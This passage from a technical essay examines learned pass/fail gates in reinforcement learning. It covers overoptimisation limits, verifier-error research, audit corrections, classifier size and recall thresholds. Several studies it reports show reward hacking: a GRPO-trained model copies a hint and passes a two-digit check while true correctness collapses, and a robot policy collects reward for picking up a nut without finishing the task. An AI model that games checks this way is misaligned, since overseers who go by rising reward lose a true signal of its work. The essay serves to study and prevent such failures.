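Raising the permitted KL divergence, K, can't help once K exceeds roughly log(pM), and optimising further against the reward model may do harm. Here M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

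Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range of data, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the human judge. For their smallest reward model, the best gain from best-of-n sampling followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the main finding is that returns diminish sharply, whichever of the two logarithmic formulas is right.

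A pass/fail reward can never exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. The problem can return, however, when the gate is a threshold on a score. Kwa and colleagues also found that if the score's errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back down towards the reference average, because almost every output that passes does so through an extreme error.

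Light tails don't protect against this if the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is noisy only for mediocre outputs, those with a quality between −1 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, mediocre outputs above a threshold of 4 outnumber excellent ones by more than 500 to 1. A stricter threshold can also help, as it did in the film-review experiment by Rho and Lee. Whether it helps depends on the errors near the threshold, and the designer needs true labels to find out.

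### How failures grow across prompts

Even the ideal policy preserves the mix only within each prompt. Suppose a training set consists of an easy prompt and a hard one, used equally often. On the easy prompt, 60% of the reference outputs are good and pass, and 2% are accepted failures. On the hard prompt, 2% are good and pass, and 8% are accepted failures. The gate rejects everything else. The table gives the averages over the two prompts:

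| | Good outputs | Accepted failures | Failures as a share of accepted outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference | 31.0% | 5.0% | 13.9% |
| Ideal policy, b = 0.5 | 49.2% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Ideal policy, everything passes | 58.4% | 41.6% | 41.6% |

When every output passes the gate, the easy prompt gives 96.8% good outputs and 3.2% failures, and the hard prompt gives 20% good outputs and 80% failures. These proportions are the same as among each prompt's accepted outputs before training. The overall share of failures triples because the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted outputs, up from 10 in 72.

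True success has also nearly doubled, so a designer might reasonably prefer the trained policy. But the gate caught most of the reference policy's failures on the hard prompt, and it accepts the trained policy's failures. A system that relied on rejections to trigger human review would lose that signal on the prompts where people most needed it.

Training against a gate can multiply the rate of any kind of failure by at most 1 divided by the gate's acceptance rate on reference outputs. This limit applies to each prompt separately, and on the hard prompt it is 10. Using the overall acceptance rate of 36% gives a limit of 1/0.36, or 2.8, which is too low. Accepted failures grow from 5% to 41.6%, more than eight times.

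GRPO can make the imbalance worse early in training. After its usual rescaling within a group, an accepted output has a weight of √((1 − a)/a), where a is the group's acceptance rate. The weight is 3.0 on the hard prompt and 0.78 on the easy one, so an accepted output gets almost four times the weight on the hard prompt, where four out of five accepted outputs are failures.

### What gradient training does to the mix

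Real training changes a network's parameters in small steps, and the same parameters affect good outputs, accepted failures and rejected outputs. An update therefore may not raise the probabilities of good outputs and accepted failures in proportion. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when it won't. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check gives each output a reward of 0 or 1. The paper's check is a fixed program, but the mathematics applies equally to a fixed learned gate.

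They assume that the gate never rejects a correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in infinitely small steps, without a KL penalty. Let p be the acceptance rate and q the share of accepted outputs that are failures. Acceptance then never falls, and the share of all outputs that are correct, p(1 − q), changes at this rate:

(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

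The first part is the increase in correctness as more outputs pass, and the second is the decrease as failures replace correct outputs. Whenever the decrease is larger than the increase, reward rises while correctness falls.

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues use three directions in the space of the network's parameters. Each one, s_good, s_fail or s_rej, is the direction that most quickly raises the log probability of correct outputs, accepted failures or rejected outputs. They prove that q grows exactly when:

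(s_fail − s_good) · (s_good − s_rej) + q × |s_fail − s_good|² > 0

They call the first term leakage. It is positive when a change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also tends to favour accepted failures over correct outputs. Suppose a summariser's long summaries often contradict the source, its good summaries are shorter, and its vague ones are shortest. Learning to write less would first replace contradictory summaries with good ones, then good ones with vague ones. Leakage can also be negative, which protects correct outputs.

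The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Accepted failures contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

In their simplest example, a prompt has one correct output, one accepted failure and one rejected output, each with its own adjustable parameter. The failure's share of accepted outputs then grows if the failure is more probable than the correct output, and shrinks if it is less probable. I applied their equations to the two prompts above. By the time acceptance reaches 99%, failures make up 98.9% of accepted outputs on the hard prompt, compared with 80% under the ideal policy, and correct outputs have dropped from 2% to 1.1%. On the easy prompt, the failure share falls from 3.2% to 0.4%. Average success on the two prompts is about 50%, compared with 58.4% under the ideal policy.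 Moya and colleagues caution that this pattern comes from how the example assigns its parameters, and that a neural network need not follow it.

A larger simulation used 8 prompts with 48 possible responses to each, and two-thirds of the initial outputs passed the gate. When failures made up 10% of accepted outputs at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. With the initial failure share held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make correctness fall early, fall late or never fall, so a gate's error rates aren't enough to predict what training will do.

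They then trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing digits and asked the model to convert six digits into twelve. An answer was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the gate checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with only the last two digits correct, so copying the hint was an easy way to pass. Before reinforcement learning, the model passed 69.5% of the time and was correct 30.5% of the time. After 20 rounds, it passed 99.4% of the time and was correct 2.2% of the time. If the proportion of accepted answers that were correct had stayed the same, the model would have been correct about 44% of the time.

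The task made this failure likely because Moya and colleagues put the hint in every prompt and had already trained the model on demonstrations of copying it. The experiment shows how quickly GRPO can amplify an exploit the model has already learned, but not how often a policy would discover one on its own.

### What the training record can't reveal

A developer watching that run would have seen the reward climb towards 100%. Moya and colleagues prove that more logging would not have helped. The training record in their proof includes every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no information about correctness beyond the gate's verdicts.

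The proof of the first result compares a world where every accepted output is correct with one where some accepted outputs are failures. The gate gives the same verdicts in both, so the policy receives the same rewards and makes the same updates, and the two records are statistically identical. Any monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise false alarms in the first world exactly as often as it detects failures in the second.

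Knowing that some accepted outputs are failures isn't enough for a monitor to tell which ones. If the accepted outputs include both correct ones and failures, swapping the label on every one leaves the record unchanged. For any particular accepted output, a monitor that sees only the record must therefore be wrong at least half the time under at least one of the two labellings.

The same swap shows that no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to work. If an update makes failures rarer without reducing correct outputs under one labelling, it makes correct outputs rarer without reducing failures under the other. This includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't affect whether it moves towards correct outputs or failures.

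Moya and colleagues show that the penalty limits the total change. If training starts at the reference, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − a)/b, where a is the reference's acceptance rate and b is the penalty weight. The probability of an accepted failure can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence. But when a is 0.355 and b is 0.05, that limit is about 2.5, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. Raising b to 10 lowers the limit to 0.18, but the ideal policy would then raise acceptance only from 35.5% to 37.8%.

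The proofs cover only monitors that have no information about the task. They show that no dashboard of rewards, divergences and gradient norms can guarantee that a rising acceptance rate reflects real improvement. But a person who reads the outputs, or a program that checks the answer for the required twelve correct digits, can immediately rule out one of the two worlds.

### Adding true labels

An oracle can supply the missing information by auditing accepted outputs, labeling each one it checks as correct or not. Moya and colleagues use these audits to estimate which change to the parameters would make accepted failures more probable, and they subtract that change from each training step. If they audit only a quarter of accepted outputs, they count each failure they find four times, which makes the estimate right on average.

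Simple subtraction can also suppress correct outputs, because correct outputs and failures share parameters. The projected correction removes the part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so at that moment acceptance grows as fast as it would without the correction. Since every accepted output is either correct or a failure, any probability the correction takes from failures must go to correct outputs. The paper proves that failures become rarer and correct outputs more common if the audits cover every failure the policy can produce and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the push from the reward.

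In the digit task, both versions of the correction reversed the collapse. The figures are averages over five runs, except for the shared starting point:

| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Pass the gate | Correct | Accepted failures |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple subtraction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
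| Simple subtraction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs took an average of 72 labels per run with the projected correction, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected version was correct 85.0% of the time on a small set of calibration prompts, against 65.6% for simple subtraction. Moya and colleagues did not compare either version with using the audited labels directly as the reward, so the experiment is better evidence that true labels help than that this is a good way to use them.

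Exact labels were easy to get in this task, and nearly all the failures came from one trick, so a few audits were enough to identify the direction to avoid. A policy that fails in many unrelated ways would probably need many more audits. If audits are rare, each failure they find gets a large weight, and a single noisy estimate can push the policy the wrong way. Systematically wrong labels would also make the correction wrong, no matter how many the developer collected. The guarantees hold for exact gradients, but practical training uses sampled gradients and adaptive step sizes.

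The assumption most likely to fail for a learned classifier is that the gate never rejects a correct output. AceMath-7B-RM, for example, often rejects correct outputs. Without the assumption, Moya and colleagues' condition still determines how the mix of accepted outputs changes, and the training record is no more informative than before, but the guarantee for the audit correction no longer covers total correctness. Suppose 30% of a policy's outputs are correct and the gate rejects two-fifths of those. Training against the gate tends to eliminate the rejected correct outputs, which make up 12% of all outputs. The share of outputs that are both correct and accepted then has to rise from 18% to more than 30% before the policy is correct more often than it was at the start. Audits of accepted outputs alone would never reveal the loss.

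## Building the classifier: when a small one is enough

A gate has to judge every output the policy produces in training. With 512 prompts per batch, 8 outputs per prompt, and 100,000 batches, that would be about 410 million calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* estimates 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for a specialised model and half a second to five seconds for a large language model. Run one after another, these calls would take seven weeks to eleven months with the specialised model and 6 to 65 years with the large one.

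Developers run many calls in parallel, so GPU time is a better measure of cost. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to read one token. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per call, a verdict without written reasoning, and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second:

| Size of classifier | 410 million calls | 480,000 calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150 million parameters | 85 GPU-hours | 0.1 GPU-hours |
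| 1.5 billion parameters | 850 GPU-hours | 1 GPU-hour |
| 70 billion parameters | 39,800 GPU-hours | 47 GPU-hours |

The second column of figures matches the length of the experiment in *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained on 5,000 questions, with 12 passes and 8 outputs per question. In a run that short, most developers would have enough compute for the 70-billion-parameter judge, and the savings from a small classifier would not justify its extra errors. Over 410 million calls, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model instead saves about 39,000 GPU-hours.

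### Why a narrow check can need less capacity

A model's capacity, the range of functions it can learn, generally grows with its number of parameters. A quality judge has to recognise correctness, completeness, relevance and tone, and weigh them differently depending on the prompt. A gate that looks for patients' names in hospital transcripts only has to find names and tell patients from staff. Because fewer features are relevant, the classifier needs fewer examples to learn which features matter.

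Training examples with narrow labels also tend to contradict each other less. The boundary between pass and fail is often simpler too, because it depends less on context. An answer that includes a patient's name fails regardless of what else it says, whereas extra detail improves some answers and spoils others.

Sometimes a larger model has already done most of the work. A linear probe takes the internal activations h that a frozen model produces when it reads the output, and estimates the probability that the output has the property:

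p = σ(w·h + b)

If h has 4,096 activations, training only has to fit 4,097 numbers, one weight for each activation plus the bias b. Researchers have built lie detectors this way. A probe can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations, so it works only if the frozen model already represents something close to the property. It can also save less compute than its size suggests, because the large model still has to run to produce the activations.

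Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, offers indirect evidence that narrowing the task can make up for size. Pan fine-tuned encoders, which are language models that read a whole text at once and don't write a reply. Some were specialists in one domain and one was a generalist. The table gives their accuracy at picking the better of two responses:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
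| Specialists, 150 million parameters | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Generalist, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Specialists, 400 million | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

The 150-million-parameter specialists beat the much larger generalist on chat and reasoning and nearly matched it on safety. The best reasoning specialists came from a method that makes only restricted changes to the original weights. Pan thinks this suggests that much of the ability was already in those weights, but the explanation is tentative because Pan did not test each part of the training method separately.

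The specialists were weakest on chat, the most open-ended domain, where even the larger ones scored 11 points below the 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison also favors the specialists because they saw both responses together, which the benchmark's official format does not allow. They can only compare responses, so none of them could serve as a gate without further training.

### Three conditions, and a robot that meets them

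A small classifier has a good chance of working when the property it checks for is visible in its input, its training data includes varied examples of failure, and the outputs it judges in use resemble those it was trained on. Checking whether a robot has finished a simple task can meet all three conditions.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learned tasks such as pushing a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a timing belt around pulleys. For each task, an operator steered the robot through about ten attempts and pressed a button whenever the task was complete. This took around five minutes and typically produced 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier was ResNet-10, a small vision network pretrained on ordinary photographs, with two new layers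 on top.

These classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task. The reward was positive when the classifier judged the task complete and zero otherwise, apart from a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements. Most policies trained for 1 to 2.5 hours, and all reached a 100% success rate. Policies that only imitated human demonstrations averaged 49.7%.

Luo and colleagues carefully chose camera views for each task and cropped the images to the relevant area so that success was visible. The workspace stayed the same, and an inserted memory card looks much the same however the robot inserted it. People also gave 20 to 30 demonstrations per task and corrected the robot as it learned, so the robot's success wasn't due to the classifier alone. For one task, knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, a person judged each attempt instead of the classifier.

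A classifier with high accuracy can still accept many failed attempts. Suppose it is 97% accurate on 1,200 images with the same mix of successes and failures as the training set. If all 36 errors are false acceptances, the false acceptance rate is 3.6%. But an attempt can last 100 steps, and the classifier judges the robot's state at each one. If errors were independent, an unsuccessful attempt would have a 97% chance of at least one false acceptance. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring images look alike, but a robot that found one wrongly accepted position could return to it in every attempt. For some tasks, Luo and colleagues collected extra images of false positives and false negatives, which is an easy way to remove such errors.

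A much larger general-purpose model can do worse than a small classifier. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, given a general description of the task and no examples, to judge a simulated robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The model often labeled the attempt a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The policy learned to collect this reward and never completed the task.

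They improved the judge without retraining it. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions, and they kept each rewrite that reduced errors on 3 to 10 demonstrations. Together with the study by Luo and colleagues, this suggests that a few examples of the exact property being judged can matter more than general ability. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show that the smaller network is the better judge.

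How large the classifier must be depends on how hard the property is to check. "Does the transcript contain a patient's name?" and "Is this proof correct?" are both yes-or-no questions, but the second can require expert mathematics. The contract for medical summaries, that no statement contradicts the source, falls between them. Comparing two percentages is easy, but noticing that "well tolerated" contradicts a table of side effects takes real understanding. Using a gate to check one fixed property is also easier than applying any principle to any response, which Wang and colleagues trained their model to do.

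### Collecting the examples

Training data for a gate should include acceptable outputs, ordinary failures and near misses. Ordinary failures come from sampling the policy and labelling what it produces. Near misses are failures that differ from an acceptable output in one important detail. For the medical summaries, a designer could change "not advised over age 75" to "not advised under age 75". Without near misses, the classifier can do well by learning only that bad summaries tend to be long or clumsy.

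If one language model makes all the near misses by editing good summaries, the classifier may learn to detect the editing instead of the flaws. To prevent this, the designer can have the same model make harmless edits too, such as changing "cut strokes from 5% to 3%" to "two fewer strokes per 100 patients", and label the results acceptable. Training on acceptable outputs in unusual forms also makes the gate less likely to reject good work.

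Xu and colleagues similarly used a 72-billion-parameter model to rewrite correct math answers in other notations, then used language models to check that the new versions were still correct. Gumbsch and colleagues got near misses with little extra work by cutting each demonstration at every time step, because the clips that end just before completion look very much like success.

The designer should also add degenerate outputs, such as an empty string, a sentence cut off halfway, random characters, a single punctuation mark and a copy of the prompt. A normal policy rarely produces these, so mistakes on them barely affect measured accuracy. If 1 in 10,000 test outputs is empty, a gate that accepts every empty output loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Yet a policy can easily learn to produce empty outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a pass/fail judge in which 5 of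 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers.

Labelling these outputs can expose a gap in the contract. For example, an empty summary passes the contract for medical summaries because it contradicts nothing. The designer can amend the contract to require at least one complete statement about the source, or use a simple rule to reject empty and truncated outputs before classification. If the labellers marked such outputs as failures without a change to the contract, they and the classifier would be using different definitions.

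The amount of data a classifier needs depends on how varied its inputs are. Luo and colleagues managed with about 1,200 images because each classifier judged one task in one workspace. Xu and colleagues used more for *TinyV* because the same answer can appear in many forms. They collected 638,000 labelled answers and trained on 159,000 of them, half correct and half incorrect.

The designer should split the data into training and test sets by prompt, so that all outputs to the same prompt are in the same set. If there are eight outputs per prompt and the designer instead puts a random fifth of all outputs in the test set, more than 99.99% of test outputs will have at least one other output to the same prompt in the training set. The classifier could then learn which drug names or figures go with failure for that prompt, and its test score would be too high. An edited near miss should also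 stay in the same set as the original, and with robots, all images from one attempt should stay together.

### Choosing the size

A sensible procedure is to start with the smallest candidate and stop when a larger one no longer helps. The first candidate is a linear probe, which is quick to fit and shows whether a simple signal exists. It should use a frozen model's activations, because the policy's own activations change during training. A small encoder comes next, then a language model with one or two billion parameters. The designer also runs a large judge on the same test set for comparison. People should label the test set, or at least the near misses and the outputs on which the candidates disagree, because a small model trained on a large judge's labels will tend to copy the judge's mistakes.

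If the small model and the large judge both do badly, the input may lack the necessary information or the labels may be inconsistent, and a bigger classifier won't fix either problem. If only the small model does badly, the designer can retrain it on half the data and compare its test errors with those of the full-data version. If the half-data version clearly makes more errors, more examples will probably help. If the error rate hardly changes and the model also makes many errors on its training examples, it probably lacks capacity.

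The classifier's form matters as well as its size. Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers, which output their verdict as text, in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers, which output a class directly, stayed robust. This favours a plain classifier over a small chatbot with a grading prompt. But an ordinary classification layer isn't always best, since Pan got better results by having encoders fill in a missing word.

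### A small model with a limited job

TinyV is a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, designed to correct one kind of mistake made by the rule-based programs often used in mathematics training. These programs compare the policy's final answer with a reference answer, and can reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Two large language models re-examined about 226,000 answers that one such program had rejected, and agreed that 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

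Such errors hurt GRPO training because the model learns nothing from a group whose outputs all receive the same reward. Early in one training run, the program found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, but according to the language models' labels, the true figure was 35%.

TinyV checks an answer only if the rule-based program rejects it, so it can add acceptances but not remove them. It receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then confirms or overturns the rejection. Whether this helps depends on how many rejected answers are correct. Suppose that TinyV recovers 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect ones. If 38.5% of rejected answers are correct, it accepts about 35 correct answers and 3 incorrect ones for every 100 it checks. If only 2% are correct, it accepts about 2 correct answers and 5 incorrect ones.

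Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with and without TinyV and tested them on four sets of problems:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | With TinyV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

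The large gains are on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions where the rule-based program had wrongly rejected an answer. A language model graded that test, but the program graded the other three tests, so it may have rejected some correct answers there too.

Using TinyV added only about 6% overhead to training. A version that wrote out an analysis before each verdict trained policies about equally well, but a run took 54 hours instead of 19. A small model is probably enough here because it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether two short expressions mean the same thing. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by a bad argument still passes.

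A small classifier can also be useful if a dependable check follows it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments*, wanted software projects that would build and run automatically, to use as practice environments for AI agents. They trained a reward model to score code files from 0 to 1 and discarded projects that averaged below 0.2. About 17% of the remaining projects built successfully, compared with 9% of a random sample. The classifier is poor by most standards, but the build step rejects every project it wrongly accepts. Getting the same 32,325 working environments by random selection would have taken about 359,000 build attempts instead of 196,000.

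The later check can't recover good projects that the filter discarded. If 9% of all 900,000 collected projects would have built, the filter lost about three-fifths of the usable ones. Wu and colleagues could tolerate that loss because they had more projects than they needed, but it would be too high for a policy that rarely produces an acceptable output.

### A small verifier that fell short

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, gave a small model a much harder property to check. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, each with three tests. In two of the experiments, a language model read the program and predicted whether it would pass each test, without running anything. These predictions determined the reward. Plesner and colleagues then ran the real tests on 90 other problems. The scores below are close to the average share of tests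 passed, with a deduction for badly formatted answers:

| Source of the training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Verifier with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| Verifier with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Both verifiers had recall above 90% on acceptable outputs, so the small one still rewarded most of them, but its precision was lower. The policy's real score peaked early, then fell while the small verifier's ratings kept rising. This pattern would be expected if the policy was learning to produce errors that the verifier missed, although Plesner and colleagues did not identify any particular trick. Randomly reversing the real test results for 20% of groups did far less damage, so the kind of error probably matters as well as the rate.

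The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Plesner and colleagues ran each verifier once and measured it on the outputs of the policy it had trained. A weaker policy writes fewer correct programs, which lowers precision even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. The larger verifier also uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs more memory than the small one but not more computation. Still, predicting what a program will do is much harder than recognising that 1/2 equals 0.5, so a few billion parameters may not be enough for both.

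### Why offline accuracy is only a rough guide

*xVerify* (2025) presents a family of models that check the answers in long reasoning responses. The smallest has only half a billion parameters, and it beat every other method in the comparison except GPT-4o. A model that small would take little compute to use as a reward, but its accuracy might not hold during training, because those results come from fixed sets of responses and training against xVerify would change the responses it has to check.

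A verifier's error rates can change a great deal as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Stronger models make more plausible mistakes, and a small classifier trained on obvious mistakes may be unable to recognise them. A large judge is not necessarily safer, since single symbols and stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's average false acceptance rate to 80.6%.

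Offline tests can eliminate bad candidates, since a classifier that misses ordinary failures in a fixed test set will probably miss them in training too. For a fair comparison, a developer should run the remaining ones on the same pool of outputs, which Plesner and colleagues did not do. The pool should include outputs from partly trained policies, because early outputs may not contain the failures that training makes common. If two classifiers score about the same, a short training run against each, scored with true labels, is a better way to choose between them than a one-point difference in offline accuracy.

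## Setting the threshold for high recall on validation data

Once a designer has settled on a classifier, the threshold determines how its errors divide between good outputs that the gate rejects and bad ones that it accepts. Designers who want high recall on acceptable outputs can set it in four steps:

1. Collect outputs to prompts that the classifier never trained on, and get true labels from the oracle.
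2. Score the acceptable outputs and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a recall target, such as 95%, and place the threshold at the matching low quantile, so that 5% of these outputs score below it.
4. Fix the threshold, then measure both recall and the false acceptance rate on a second labelled set with different prompts.

Suppose a designer has 300 acceptable summaries, and the sixteenth-lowest score among them is 0.42. A threshold of 0.42 accepts 285 of them and rejects 15, which meets a recall target of 95%. Any lower threshold would also meet the target but could accept more unacceptable summaries, so the designer chooses the highest threshold that meets it.

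The second set is necessary because a threshold can overfit the data used to choose it. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained several classifiers to predict whether a small language model had answered a question correctly. Using nine-tenths of their validation data, they set one classifier's threshold so that 97% of the answers it accepted were correct. On the remaining tenth, only 94.2% of accepted answers were correct, so the error rate was almost twice the target. Their best classifier met all its targets on the held-out data, but a designer can't know in advance whether their own classifier will.

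Steps 2 and 3 don't use the unacceptable outputs in the first set, so those outputs could give one fair estimate of the false acceptance rate. But if the designer dislikes that estimate and adjusts the target, the threshold is then being fitted to those outputs too.

The estimate also needs a fair number of unacceptable outputs. If the gate accepts 30 of 300, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 14%. Even if it accepts none of the 300, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

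### Why designers favour recall

A policy can learn from a good output only if the gate accepts it. Suppose 5% of a policy's outputs are good and GRPO samples a group of eight per prompt. With 95% recall, 32% of groups contain at least one good output that the gate accepts. With the 61% recall of AceMath-7B-RM, the strict reward model described earlier, only 22% do. In the remaining groups, the gate either accepts nothing, which gives no signal, or accepts only bad outputs.

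False rejections also distort what the policy learns, because they are rarely spread evenly across correct responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. They also cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

A gate can meet an overall recall target while rejecting many acceptable outputs on hard prompts. If hard prompts supply a tenth of the acceptable outputs, a gate that rejects half of that tenth and accepts all the other acceptable outputs has 95% recall. The designer should therefore measure recall separately for each kind of prompt that matters.

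The target also places no limit on false acceptances. A gate that accepts everything has 100% recall, and a poor classifier may have to accept nearly everything to reach 95%.

### How many examples a recall target needs

The threshold of 0.42 has 95% recall on the 300 summaries the designer used to set it. Its recall on new summaries will probably differ, and is slightly more likely than not to be below 95%.

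To see why, imagine the ideal threshold, the score that exactly 5% of all the acceptable summaries the policy might write would fall below. The number of the designer's 300 summaries that score below it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 15. If 15 or fewer do, the designer's threshold, the sixteenth-lowest score, is above the ideal and so too strict. The chance of this is 57%. Using the fifteenth-lowest score instead lowers the chance only to 46%.

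A designer who wants to be confident of meeting the target must choose a lower threshold. The simplest choice is the lowest score of any acceptable output in the sample. With n acceptable outputs, this threshold has a true recall below 95% only if all n score above the threshold that gives exactly 95% recall, which happens with probability 0.95^n. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the designer needs at least 59 acceptable outputs to be 95% confident of 95% recall. To be equally confident of 99% recall, the designer needs at least 299.

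With more examples, some can fall below the threshold. If m of them do, the chance that true recall is under 95% is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and a 5% success rate is m or less. For n = 300, that is 3.4% when m is 8 and 6.5% when m is 9. The designer can therefore allow 8 and should use the ninth-lowest score. The table gives the limits for other sample sizes, all for a 95% target and 95% confidence:

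| Acceptable outputs in sample | Most that can score below the threshold | Recall on the sample | Average recall on new outputs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 0 | 100% | 98.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 300 | 8 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 96.2% | 96.1% |

Small samples make the gate looser than it needs to be. With 59 examples, the average true recall is more than three points above the target, and the lower threshold causes extra false acceptances. Labelling more examples lets the designer raise the threshold without losing confidence.

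These figures assume that the examples are independent, but several outputs to the same prompt usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight outputs to the same question, although differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of it. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation. With k at 8 and ρ at 0.53, 300 outputs count as about 64 independent ones, which is barely enough to certify 95% recall. Scoring one acceptable output from each of 300 prompts avoids this correlation, though recall then gives every prompt equal weight.

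### When acceptable outputs are rare

Finding 300 acceptable outputs requires checking a great many if the policy rarely produces one. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*. They worked with biologists at Stanford who had about nine months of video of flowering bushes and wanted to find at least 90% of the frames with hummingbirds. Fewer than one frame in 1,000 had any. An image classifier could score every frame, but people could check only a small sample.

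Earlier systems labelled a random sample and took the highest threshold with 90% recall on it. Kang and colleagues ran this method 100 times on each of several datasets, and it missed the target in up to half of the runs, as binomial arithmetic predicts. On a set of 50,000 photographs that included 50 of hummingbirds, recall was as low as 20%. A random sample of 1,000 of those photographs would contain one hummingbird on average, which is too few to estimate a fifth or tenth percentile.

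Their own method, SUPG, takes a recall target γ, a number of labels s and an acceptable probability of failure δ. It first finds the threshold that meets the target on the sample, then replaces γ with a stricter target:

γ′ = U / (U + L)

U is an upper estimate of the share of all items that are acceptable and score at or above the first threshold, and L is a lower estimate of the share that are acceptable and score below it. Each estimate is the corresponding sample average, plus (for U) or minus (for L) (σ/√s) × √(2 log(2/δ)), where σ is the standard deviation. The final threshold is the highest one with a recall of γ′ on the sample.

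Suppose the designer labels 1,000 random outputs and finds 300 acceptable, with 285 above the first threshold and 15 below. With δ at 5%, U is 0.324, L is 0.0046, and γ′ is 98.6%. At most 4 of the 300 acceptable outputs can fall below the final threshold, whereas the exact binomial count allows 8. For a plain random sample like this one, the binomial count is simpler and gives a stricter gate.

SUPG's main advantage comes from how it chooses which items to label. It samples mostly in proportion to the square root of the classifier's score, which finds many more acceptable items than uniform sampling would, and then reweights the sampled items to correct for the uneven sampling. It spreads a tenth of the sampling probability evenly over all items, in case the classifier gives some acceptable ones very low scores. With δ at 5%, SUPG met its recall targets as guaranteed. For the hummingbird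 photographs, Kang and colleagues estimated that the labels would cost $80, compared with $4,000 for labelling everything.

The guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation, which Kang and colleagues found reliable with more than 100 labels. The guarantee covers only recall, so if the scores are useless, SUPG can still meet the target by selecting almost everything. Kang and colleagues also warn that guaranteeing both recall and precision could take an unlimited number of labels.

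### A loose gate and a strict one

A designer who meets a recall target may still wonder whether the target was a good one. Consider two thresholds on the same classifier:

| | Loose gate | Strict gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall on acceptable outputs | 95% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 2% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Precision when 30% of outputs are acceptable | 80.3% | 94.5% |
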